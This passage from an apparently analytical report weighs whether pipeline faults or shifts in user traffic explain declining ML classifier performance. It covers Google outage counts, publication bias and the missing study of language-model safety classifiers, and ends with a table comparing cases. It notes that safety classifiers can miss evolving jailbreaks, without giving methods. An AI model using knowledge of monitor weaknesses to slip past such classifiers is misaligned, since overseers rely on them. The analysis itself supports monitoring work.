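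Ranking models like these use many separately stored facts about each user and item, any of which can be missing or out of date. A guard model that reads only the conversation has fewer such inputs, so pipeline problems may matter less for it than for the ranking models.

### Counting outages at Google

The best-known count of causes comes from a review of outages in one of Google's largest machine-learning pipelines. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, drew on almost 15 years of experience and concluded that machine learning itself was not the main cause of most outages. They classified each outage by whether it was related to machine learning and whether it was related to distributed systems (many computers working together).

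Huyen (2022), in *Data distribution shifts and monitoring*, reports that 60 of 96 failures (62.5%) had causes not directly related to machine learning. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, reports that 30% of causes were "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". The remaining 36 failures in Huyen's count are 37.5% of the total, which is higher than McGlohon's 30%. Some causes may have been related to machine learning without being inherent to it.

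Neither figure measures the pipeline's share of a performance gap. Judging by Huyen's examples, pipeline faults fall into both categories of the count. Her examples of failures unrelated to machine learning include incorrectly joined data, which is a pipeline fault, and a job scheduler's mistake, which might only delay a new model. Her list of failures specific to machine learning includes users changing over time, but also changes to the training pipeline that engineers fail to copy to the live one.

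An outage count also gives every event the same weight, and it might never include a classifier that loses a point of recall every month. Huyen expects the share of ordinary software failures to fall as tools for running machine learning improve, so a count that ended in 2020 may overstate today's share.

### Which investigations companies publish

In most of the company cases above, the cause was a pipeline fault, but companies probably publish such cases more often than others. A bug is easier to explain to customers than a slow change in users because it has a start date and a repair. Suppose 100 classifiers lose accuracy, 40 mainly because of pipeline changes and 60 mainly because of changes in user traffic. If companies publish half of the pipeline cases and one in 20 of the traffic cases, readers see 20 pipeline cases and three traffic cases. The pipeline would appear to be the main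 cause in 87% of cases, although its true share was 40%.

How problems are discovered adds to the bias. Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*, observes that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is often first to notice an incident. People notice sudden failures more easily than gradual ones and, with safety classifiers, wrongful blocks more easily than misses.

Companies also have different incentives to publish in the two cases. Anthropic published its postmortem partly to rebut the suspicion that it had deliberately reduced quality to save computing power. A company whose safety classifier had started to miss new attacks would have good reason to keep quiet, because attackers could use a public account to learn what works.

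Other biases make pipeline faults look less common than they are. A fault that nobody finds never becomes a published case, and the team may attribute the decline to changes in user traffic instead. Huyen writes that internal errors cause a large percentage of what looks like data shift on monitoring dashboards, but she gives no figure. The Michigan team found the 256-character limit only after publishing its study, even though it had been looking for that kind of fault.

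Academic researchers also find it easier to study traffic than pipelines, because they can collect dated prompts but rarely have access to a company's live system.

Even changes over time get less attention than they could. Zhou and colleagues checked the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning for health and found that none had evaluated its models over time. One possible reason is that hospitals commonly remove dates from records before releasing them publicly. Privacy also hindered Anthropic's investigation, because its engineers had only limited access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

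### The missing study of safety classifiers

No published study seems to have measured how much of the decline in a safety classifier guarding a language model came from pipeline changes and how much came from traffic changes. Researchers have measured the two effects separately. Shire and Kim kept the prompts fixed and changed the guarded model, while Piet and colleagues kept the pipeline fixed and let the jailbreaks change. Their results can't be combined to calculate each cause's share of a single decline, because they involve different classifiers, traffic and measures of error. Williams and colleagues used the design closest to the hospital study's, but they didn't apply it to a classifier.

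Companies could separate the two causes internally, since they have both the traffic and the pipeline, but their public documents don't do so. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, for instance, warns Codex users that the company's classifiers may flag harmless work and send it to a less capable model. It asks users to report such mistakes but gives no error rate or breakdown of causes.

The table compares the cases by what the investigators held fixed. "Strength" refers to the evidence about which cause was larger, not to the overall quality of the work.

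| Case | What stayed fixed | Larger cause | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan infection model | The model, and either the data route or the year | Pipeline for AUROC, time for Brier score | Best design, but wide intervals |
| Sepsis models (Yang and colleagues) | Patients and training settings, with and without diagnosis codes | Pipeline for the neural network; no effect of the codes on logistic regression | Moderate; retrained models, no intervals |
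| 2008 record system (Zhou and colleagues, on Nestor's study) | Patients, while the grouping of entries and the training years changed | Probably pipeline | Moderate; two changes in one repair |
| Diagnosis codes and deaths (Fernández-Narro) | Nothing; models compared across years | Pipeline a major source, no shares given | Weak; association in time |
| Sepsis alerts in the pandemic (DHInsights) | Nothing | Change in patients | Weak to moderate; timing and a medical explanation |
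| Claude's answers (Anthropic) | Code and input, for the compiler fault | Pipeline | Strong that the bugs did harm, weaker that they explain every complaint |
| Codex (Tibo) | Test tasks or requests, while software and hardware varied | Neither; small faults and changed use | Moderate against one large fault, weak on the effect of users |
| Bot detector (Cloudflare) | Live traffic continued while engineers restored the old file | Pipeline | Strong, for one sudden outage |
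| Pinterest's purchase predictions (daily.dev) | Time period, with old and new models running together | Pipeline | Moderate; a missing improvement, not a decline |
| DoorDash's ranking model (Song and colleagues) | Not clear | Pipeline | Moderate if the repairs alone closed the gap |
| Google's outages (Papasian and Underwood) | Nothing; past outages sorted by type | Can't be determined | Weak; categories don't match the two causes |
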